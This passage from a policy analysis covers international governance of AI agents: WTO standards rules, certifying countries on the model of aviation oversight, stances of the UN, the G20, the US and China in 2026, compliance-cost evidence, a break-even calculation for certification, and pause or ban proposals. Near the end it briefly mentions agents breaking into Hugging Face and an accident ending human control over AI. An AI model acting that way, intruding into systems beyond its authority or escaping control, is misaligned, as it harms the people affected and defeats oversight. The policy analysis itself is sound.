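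In 2002, Peru relied on this duty to win a challenge to an EU rule that allowed only one species, common in European waters, to be sold as "sardines." Peru exported a different species, and an international food standard let sellers use the name for other species with a qualifier such as "Pacific." Similarly, if Canada's proposed standard for stopping an agent became an ISO/IEC standard, a country that required an incompatible stop signal might have to justify that requirement.

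The standard must come from a body that all WTO members can join. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's appeal judges refused to treat a dolphin-protection agreement as an international standards body, because new countries could join only by invitation. A standard from an American-led AI body open only to selected allies could fail the same test, while one from SC 42 would probably pass.

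The agreement on technical barriers covers goods, but an agent that customers reach over the internet is probably a service, and the WTO's rules on standards for services are much looser. Enforcement is also weak. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing. For now, a country can find good arguments for a shared standard in trade law, but it has little power to impose one that way.

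### Auditing countries instead of companies

No foreign inspector could examine every airline, so aviation also has a system for examining governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well its member states oversee aviation, including their laws, their licensing and how they resolve safety problems. ICAO cannot ground aircraft, but governments can act on the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration itself assesses foreign regulators against ICAO's standards. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States for more than two years, although the fault lay with Mexico's regulator.

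Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a similar system for AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, by checking whether they had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them. Members would refuse imports of products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

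The proposal describes, for example, three kinds of license. A developer would need one to train and release a model above a computing threshold, such as 10^24 operations. A company would need a second kind to train models on a large scale at all, and a third to operate a data center with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would inspect the companies, so international officials would see fewer trade secrets. A country without its own inspectors could ask the new organization to provide them.

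Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, and every government would prefer that another one make it. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should have to write restrictions on trade with uncertified countries into its own law before it can be certified. The restrictions would then apply by default, and a government would have to make an effort to avoid imposing them.

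They concede that this could unravel if an important market left. Suppose one country's AI developers earn $1 billion a year abroad, $600 million of it in member countries, and complying with the rules would cost them $200 million. Staying out would lose them the $600 million, so the country joins. If a market worth $450 million to them then leaves, the remaining members are worth only $150 million, which is less than the cost of complying, and the country would do better to leave too.

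### Who would join, and what could enforce it

Poorer countries would have good reasons to join, since they would get free or cheap inspections and keep their access to member markets. The countries with the largest developers have less to gain. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power, and that some governments might use inspections to learn a rival's secrets. To keep powerful countries interested, Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

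Alternatively, a group of aligned countries could start without the others. Aviation is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union joined ICAO only in 1970, 26 years after 52 governments negotiated the founding treaty. But few foreign airlines depended on Soviet aircraft, whereas nearly all the widely used agents that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on American models. The American sanction against Mexico was credible because Mexican airlines needed US routes. If the group refused to certify the United States, businesses in its member countries would lose most of their agents, so the proposal depends heavily on American support.

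The evidence that such a system would work is suggestive at best. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and training surely account for much of that. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36 percent of countries in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, but they admit that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell.

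In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed research on treaties and found that most had failed to achieve their aims, with trade and finance treaties the main exception. In other fields, enforcement provisions were the only design choice that seemed likely to help. These findings support adding trade penalties to an AI agreement, though they don't prove that a safety treaty with trade penalties would do as well as a trade treaty.

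The proposal would be harder to enforce for open-weight models. If a developer in an uncertified country releases one, people elsewhere can download it without anything passing through customs. The ban could still apply to the Dutch company if it sold an agent built on the model, provided somebody could prove which model the agent used. It would be nearly impossible to enforce against a business that downloaded the model for its own use. Members couldn't recall a model that people had already copied, though they could restrict the chips and data centers needed to train the next one.

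The ban on goods made with uncertified agents would also be hard to enforce, because a chair designed with an uncertified agent looks the same as any other chair. Trager and colleagues think trade law arguably lets countries restrict goods because of how they were made, but customs officers would have to rely on the manufacturer's paperwork. A narrower ban on selling or running uncertified agents would be much easier to enforce.

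### Where governments stand in late 2026

Governments now broadly agree that testing and incident reporting need international cooperation, but not on who should be in charge. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that can't afford to implement them. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation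 to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The UN's main advantage is its reach. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never taken part in a discussion of AI before. But the framework is only a request so far, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so others will have to negotiate it.

The Paris Call of November 9, posted by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is more specific. Its signers promise to work toward common evaluation methods, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and align how they classify incidents. Policymakers also recognize that the law must settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders." That would help the Moroccan hospital only if lawmakers acted on it and covered much smaller damage too. The signers agreed only to explore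 whether a permanent mechanism for sharing incident reports would help.

The Paris Call's list of signers has grown. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports a Canadian announcement that listed six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's copy lists nine governments and nine companies, including Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone, OpenAI and Anthropic. By November 23, French President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. When Stanciuc (2026) reported on the signing in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the signers, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call was too weak. The criticism is fair, since the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Macron has since argued that companies should have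 to accept its principles to get access to markets. That would bring the Paris Call closer to Trager and colleagues' proposal, but each government would have to pass a law.

Britain hopes to bring in the absent powers through the G20, whose members include the United States and China. On November 30 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 works by consensus and can't bind its members, so any compact will probably be vague where the two countries disagree. Getting them to sign a common incident form would still be more valuable than agreeing a stricter text without them.

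The United States prefers industry-led standards. NIST's agent initiative is compatible with common tests and protocols, but not clearly with an organization that could refuse to certify the United States. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that an agreement leading executives signed at a September meeting with President Donald Trump relies mostly on companies to regulate themselves.

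China is building its own rules and institutions. In May, its internet regulator and other agencies issued "implementation opinions" on the standardized use and development of agents. Such documents usually guide officials and companies and don't set penalties of their own. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, the World Internet Conference reports.

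On October 16 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already released as open source is exempt. A Chinese company might therefore need a license to install a restricted agent on a Moroccan hospital's own servers, but not to let the hospital use the same agent online. Sending a copy to a foreign testing laboratory might also need a license, which would complicate any mutual recognition of tests. The controls would have little effect on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

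### What countries could agree on first

Common definitions and a common report form are the easiest place to start, because countries could adopt them without changing their deadlines, penalties or regulators. If 30 countries each kept their own form, officials would have to reconcile 435 pairs of forms. With a shared form, each country would only have to match its records to that form.

| Step | What countries would agree on | What each would give up |
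|---|---|---|
| Definitions and report form | What counts as an incident or near miss, and which fields a report contains | Very little |
| Forwarding reports and preserving logs | Who passes a report to the country where the harm occurred, and how quickly a company must protect its logs | Some control over information |
| Recognition of tests and certificates | Test methods, and inspections of each other's laboratories and certifiers | The right to repeat every test |
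| Licensing | Who may train, sell or run the most capable systems, and who may say no | Some power over its own companies and market |

The first two steps would already help the hospital. The Dutch company would file a single notice, and the Dutch authority would forward it to Morocco. A Moroccan official could ask for the logs to be preserved the same day, while lawyers worked out who was entitled to read them.

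Even these steps require offices that many countries lack. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, but fewer than 30 percent had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and only about a fifth had them for limiting permissions and controlling deployment. Some of the money that Guterres wants for poorer countries should go to incident offices, because a common form would achieve little in a country with nobody to read it.

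Licensing is harder because governments would have to agree on when to stop a company, often one of their own. They don't yet agree on which models deserve special attention. The training compute threshold in Trager and colleagues' example is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's, and all three become less meaningful as algorithms improve. Setting a good threshold may also require knowledge that leading developers and their governments want to keep secret.

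Mistakes in licensing would also be more serious than mistakes in incident reporting. If officials put an incident in the wrong category, they can correct it in the next report. But if they wrongly refuse a license, a company may lose months of sales to a foreign rival, and if they wrongly grant one, a dangerous open-weight model may be impossible to withdraw. A government that could tolerate either mistake from its own regulator may not accept it from an international body in which its competitors vote.

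## Weighing the cost to innovation against public safety

Safety rules cost developers money most directly when a regulator refuses a license, but most of the cost comes from paperwork, testing and waiting, which burden small companies more than large ones. Developers can also gain customers from these rules if few people would otherwise trust their product. Hardly anyone has measured these effects for AI agents, so the evidence has to come from medical devices, phone apps, French employment law and British finance.

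### How rules slow innovation and how they help it

The direct cost of compliance is largely fixed, which favors big companies even when the law treats everyone alike. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimates that a new quality management system, which providers of high-risk AI need, costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Suppose the Dutch company behind the wholesaler's invoice agent has sales of €4 million a year. If it let the agent assess people's credit, a high-risk use, the setup could take 5 to 8 percent of a year's sales. A company with sales of €4 billion would spend less than 0.01 percent. The Dutch company would pay somewhat less than these estimates because it already has much of the required system in place for its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

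Uncertainty about the rules can keep a product off the market even when the company could afford to comply. The AI Act sets out principles more than detailed rules, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that this leaves companies unsure how it applies to complex technology and new uses. Small companies often have no lawyer to ask, and even large companies that can afford lawyers may decide to withhold a product. Meta, for example, declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026).

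On the other hand, *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites research on companies that had built advanced agents but would not put them into production without a way to verify the output. A credible certificate would partly meet that need.

Rules may also prevent the kind of accident that ruins a business. In October 2023 a driverless taxi in San Francisco run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company took its driverless cars off the road across the country. GM stopped funding the robotaxis a year later, after spending more than $10 billion. The damage did not spread to the whole industry, as Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and expanded. Regulators can limit the damage in this way only if they know enough to tell one company's product from another's.

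### What the AI Act is likely to cost

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost is one of the least reliable. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation wrote that the law would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which argues for lighter rules, still uses a similar number. The estimate relies on a study by CEPS and its partners, which found that compliance could add 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk AI system. CEPS objects that the Center apparently applied the 17 percent to all spending on AI, although only about a tenth of systems would be high-risk. Correcting that alone would reduce the total to roughly €3 billion. The 17 percent figure also assumes that a company did none of the required work before the law.

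Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, reasonably included the cost of a quality management system, which European Commission staff left out because they thought most AI companies already had one. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller said the debate depends on what fraction of systems will count as high-risk. CEPS was hardly neutral either, since it did its study for the Commission.

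The official estimate is much lower. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats an estimate from the law's original impact assessment, which put the maximum cost to providers of high-risk systems at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million a year for verification. These figures assume that companies have standards to follow. Based on a survey of companies that had signed a voluntary pledge on AI, the Commission now expects costs to rise by 34 percent without standards, or by €68 million to €204 million a year. It seems to have counted the 40 percent of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Among those who gave one, the average expected increase is about 57 percent.

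The cost of complying with the EU AI Act looks small for developers of large models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated it at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the cost of building a model. The estimate allowed for five full-time staff for three months on San Francisco salaries, and for a second outside evaluation if the first failed. The analysis predates the final text of the law.

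An agent certificate would above all need thousands of test runs, repeated whenever the model, tools or permissions change, and none of these estimates includes the cost of those runs. The estimates are probably a poor guide to the cost of testing, though a fair one to the cost of paperwork.

### The price of going first

The strongest evidence on delay comes from Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), which examines US medical device approvals from 1977 to 2007. The first devices in new categories spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in the approval process than the next devices to enter. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports that the delay added about $6.7 million to the average $94 million cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Smaller companies seem to have avoided going first. Private companies with revenue under $500 million made 14 percent of the follow-on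 devices but only 7 percent of the first ones.

The technology's novelty explained little of the wait for approval. Approval times fell when the FDA, the US regulator, published objective guidelines for a type of device. This finding carries over best to agents, because a certifier could publish the tasks and pass marks for payroll agents, for example, before the first one is submitted. A wait of 7.2 months would also do more harm with agents. If a new model came out every two months, an agent would be three or four models out of date by the time it reached customers.

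Stern's comparison measures the penalty for going first. Because every device in it went through the same regulator, it cannot show how many devices the approval system kept off the market or how many patients it protected.

Two other studies of devices address that question more directly, and their findings differ. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compares coronary stents in Europe, where they reached the market sooner, with those in the United States, which required more testing. Doctors appeared to learn something valuable from the US tests. In the paper's economic model, the US rules were close to the best balance, while Europe would have gained from more testing. Parker Rogers studied types of device that the FDA had moved into a less strictly regulated category. According to the Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators*, his research links lighter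 rules to faster innovation, lower prices and safer products. If the relationship holds for every device type in the FDA's middle category, the forgone benefits could reach $55 billion a year.

The two results can both be right, because a stent belongs in the highest risk category and most of the devices in Cato's estimate do not. That would fit a risk-tiered regime that tests the database agent thoroughly and mostly leaves the drafting agent alone. Cato favors light regulation in general, but Rogers's finding on safety counts against the assumption that more testing always means less harm.

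Claims about Europe's newer medical device rules deserve more caution. Until 2026, the argument that delays under these rules reduced innovation was based largely on companies' own accounts, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a research review.

### French firms with 49 employees

Many AI laws exempt companies below a certain size, and French employment law illustrates the effects a sharp cutoff can have. A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and accept a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied how patenting changed around this threshold. An early draft used data on more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021).

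The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms usually patent more when demand grows in their export markets, but firms of that size responded less. This second finding is more convincing because managers don't control foreign demand. Using these results in a model of the economy, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules work like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and cut total innovation by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent.

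The loss was confined to incremental patents. Firms that were going to cross the threshold anyway apparently aimed for innovations big enough to justify crossing it. This is somewhat reassuring, but much of the work of making agents safer is incremental.

The researchers measured how much these labor rules reduced innovation, not whether they made workers safer, and a works council is a different burden from a safety test. The 5.7 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about rules for agents. The finding that French firms held back near a size threshold is more useful. California's heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue, so a developer at $480 million has a reason to grow slowly for a year or sell through a partner. Few developers are near that threshold today, but a certification rule that began at 50 employees would affect hundreds of software companies at the size where the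 French firms held back.

### The apps that disappeared

The most dramatic estimates of regulation's cost to innovation come from research on the GDPR. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left around the time the law took effect in May 2018, and the rate of new releases fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so the decline was not limited to unpopular apps. The researchers estimate that consumers lose 32 percent of the value they got from apps in the long run.

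A reply from researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) seriously weakens the first of these findings. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and it was also getting better at detecting copied apps and apps without a privacy policy. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, saw no similar fall, although the GDPR applied there too. Europe also accounted for less than 18 percent of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be odd for a European law to remove a third of the world's apps.

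Google's changes may also explain some of the fall in new apps, but in a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had built. Janßen and colleagues surveyed only developers still in business, so the survey may understate the effect. It may also overstate it, because people often blame a law for a product that was failing anyway. The GDPR probably deprived Europe of some useful apps, but nobody can say how many, because the law applied to almost every app, leaving few unaffected ones for comparison.

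Thousands of small developers sell simple agents on thin margins, much as they sold apps. A rule broad enough to cover all of them would drive some out of the market.

### A break-even sum

How much safety would certification have to buy to justify its cost? The following sum is an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions.

Suppose a country requires certificates for 200 high-tier agents a year, at $250,000 each, for a total of $50 million. If each agent also reaches the market six weeks late, and the delay costs its developer and customers $500,000, that adds $100 million. The benefit is a lower chance of an accident that would cost $10 billion. Software has caused damage on that scale before. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that spread through companies worldwide in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage.

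The scheme pays for itself if the drop in the yearly chance of the accident, multiplied by $10 billion, is more than $150 million. The drop therefore has to be at least 1.5 percentage points. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Yearly cost of the scheme | Drop needed in the yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million | 1.5 points |
| Certificates cost twice as much | $200 million | 2 points |
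| No delay | $50 million | 0.5 points |
| Each agent waits 7.2 months | $570 million | 5.7 points |
| The accident would cost $1 billion | $150 million | 15 points |
| The accident would cost $100 billion | $150 million | 0.15 points |
| The scheme covers 20,000 agents | $15 billion | Impossible |

The size of the accident matters most, moving the break-even point a hundredfold, while doubling the certifier's price hardly changes it. Delay has the second-largest effect, so a regulator who wants to reduce the burden should address waiting times before fees. The scheme can't cover every agent because, as the last row shows, certifying 20,000 of them would cost more than the accident, even if an accident were otherwise certain every year.

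Whether a certification scheme could achieve a drop of 1.5 points depends on how often agents would cause accidents without it. If they would cause one $10 billion accident every ten years, the scheme would have to prevent about one in seven, which seems plausible for a decent scheme. If they would cause one every hundred years, even a perfect scheme would cost more than it saved. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, but a few years of incident reports, combined with counts of the tasks agents performed, would narrow the range considerably. Reporting also costs far less than certification.

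This calculation leaves out smaller accidents. If certification also prevented $50 million a year in losses from deleted orders and misdirected payments, the break-even point would fall to 1 percentage point. The developer also bears much of the $150 million cost, while most of the $10 billion loss would fall on people outside the company, so a developer that counts only its own costs and benefits will certify too few agents.

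### Making the same protection cheaper

A presumption of conformity directly reduces uncertainty, because a company that follows the listed standard doesn't have to guess whether a regulator will accept its stop button. The Commission's figure of €68 million to €204 million a year is in effect an estimate of what standards are worth to companies under the AI Act, and Stern's result on published guidelines supports the idea. The drawback is that gaps in the standard become, in practice, gaps in the law. Those gaps matter most in tests of resistance to attacks, which go out of date quickly, so the presumption is better suited to requirements that change slowly.

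A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product on a limited number of real customers under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one, for financial startups. It accepted 118 of 375 applicants in five rounds between November 2016 and April 2019, and gave each accepted firm a case officer. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that had entered with firms that would enter in a later round. Over two years, entry increased the capital a firm raised by 15 percent, or about $700,000, and its chance of raising any by 50 percent. In a separate comparison, 75 percent of sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60 percent of similar firms outside the sandbox.

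Young firms and foreign investors accounted for more of the effect, and firms whose chief executive already knew financial law gained less. This suggests the sandbox helped by explaining the rules to firms and by reassuring investors who couldn't judge a firm themselves. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) also found benefits beyond the firms that took part. But the authority picked entrants for their promise and never published the names of those it rejected, so some of the advantage may have come from the selection. Cornelli and colleagues measured money, survival and patents, but not whether customers were harmed, which would matter most for agents.

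Staffing is the main obstacle to copying this for AI. The same national authorities are supposed to encourage innovators, explain the AI Act, supervise companies and punish them. An official who has coached a startup for six months may be slow to fine it. When the Commission proposed an additional sandbox for the whole EU, it budgeted for three full-time employees to run it, too few to give every entrant the attention that British firms received.

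Fees that vary with a company's size do little to help smaller companies. *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists BSI's prices for AI Act assessments, which BSI was still waiting for permission to carry out. The daily rate is €2,390 for examining a quality system and €4,356 for examining technical documents, with discounts of 20 percent for the smallest companies, 15 percent for small ones and 10 percent for medium ones. An assessment with ten days of each, plus the application and the cheapest annual fee, would cost about €77,000. A small company would save around €11,500 but still have to spend at least €193,000 on building a quality system. The EU's plan to extend some privileges to companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized would save them an estimated €2.5 million in total. A public fund that paid for the testing itself would help more. A discount that shrinks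 gradually as companies get larger would also help more, because a sudden cutoff would repeat the French mistake.

A law can also contain an expiry date, after which it lapses unless legislators renew it. This is useful for AI, where better algorithms have already overtaken a threshold like 10^26 operations. But a useful law can lapse by accident. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share signs of a cyberattack lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 during a budget dispute in Congress, although few members opposed it. An expiry date also gives companies a reason to delay spending on compliance in the hope that the rule will lapse. It makes more sense to let numerical thresholds and lists of tests expire, but make the duties to report incidents and to stop a runaway agent permanent.

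The most tempting offer to developers is legal protection for certified agents, which is separate from protection for companies that report incidents. Since 2018 Ohio has given companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity standard a defense against certain lawsuits over data breaches. A similar rule for agents would make a certificate worth paying for without making certification mandatory. But the history of medical devices is a reason for caution. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of the riskiest devices blocks most state-law suits over their safety. Rogers found that serious problems became rarer when the FDA moved devices to a less strictly regulated category, which fits the idea that manufacturers take more care when victims can sue. Protection would also make lenient auditors more valuable to developers. If legislators offer it at all, it should shield developers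 only from punitive damages, and only while the agent keeps to its certified permissions, so that the Moroccan hospital could still recover its losses.

### Europe buys time

The EU has responded to the burden mainly by postponing the duties. The high-risk duties for the listed areas of use were due to start in August 2026 and now start on December 2, 2027. Those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) attributes the postponement mainly to late standards and delays in appointing national authorities. Nannini and colleagues also found that no country had designated an outside examiner under the Act by early 2026.

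Some companies would have had no practical way to comply without a standard or an examiner, so some delay was hard to avoid. The claim that the delay saves money is less convincing. The Commission estimated that its whole proposal would save €297 million to €433 million a year, but more than half of that came from dropping a requirement that companies train staff about AI.

Some critics think the EU gave up too much. The European Commission conceded that the delay could postpone the law's benefits for fundamental rights, but judged this proportionate. A job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects in early 2027 could be left without those benefits. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems sold before the starting date until their design changes significantly, so a later date exempts more systems. Data protection authorities had narrower complaints, and wanted a direct role in supervising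 personal data in the EU-wide sandbox, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

Others think it gave up too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time, leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. That criticism will be hard to answer if the standards are late again. But the amendments also extended the Act's restrictions to harmful uses such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes.

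### Light rules, a federal bill, a pause or a ban

Those who want light rules can cite most of the evidence above: fixed costs fall on small firms, first products wait longest, and thresholds distort growth. The Parliament Magazine adds that Europe attracts only 7.5 percent of the world's spending on AI. It estimates that a 50-person company making an AI tool for a regulated product would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, then up to €150,000 a year. Many supporters of light rules would rely on courts to punish harm after it happens. That works for a wholesaler that can sue its supplier, but much less well for a hospital in another country or when an accident causes more damage than the developer is worth.

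Anthropic has tried to write a compromise. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic agreed that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

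A single federal law would appeal to a developer that otherwise faces a 15-day deadline in California and a 72-hour one in New York. Requiring a court's approval also protects companies from an official with a grudge. But the advocates are right about the threshold. There were weeks of warning signs before agents broke into Hugging Face, and a government lawyer could not easily have proved at any point in those weeks that a catastrophe was imminent. Leaving evaluators unlicensed would also repeat the problem of auditors whom nobody checks. A federal law that overrides state laws would be easier to defend if it were at least as strict as the laws it replaced.

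Supporters of a pause or ban reject the break-even calculation. They argue that if an accident could permanently end human control over AI, no certification fee or lost sale is large enough to weigh against it, and a test that misses one failure in a thousand offers no protection. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and to pause advanced AI development. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' warnings, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google,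 Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

The argument is stronger than its opponents usually admit, because the table above shows how quickly a larger accident changes the result. It has two weaknesses. First, a national ban would not bind developers in other countries, and no government yet has a reliable way to verify that a rival has stopped. Second, the definition of a precursor trait could cover products that people already use, which is Reason's objection to the bill. The narrower ban avoids some of these problems, but the leading developers already use AI for a growing share of their research, and someone would have to decide when that use counts as self-improvement.

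Hassabis, who wants certification in proportion to risk, has called for a balance between regulation and opportunity, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). For the wholesaler's agents, that balance does not depend on who is right about superintelligence. Even if Congress paused work on new models, businesses would keep connecting existing ones to their databases, and someone would still have to test what those agents do with the access.
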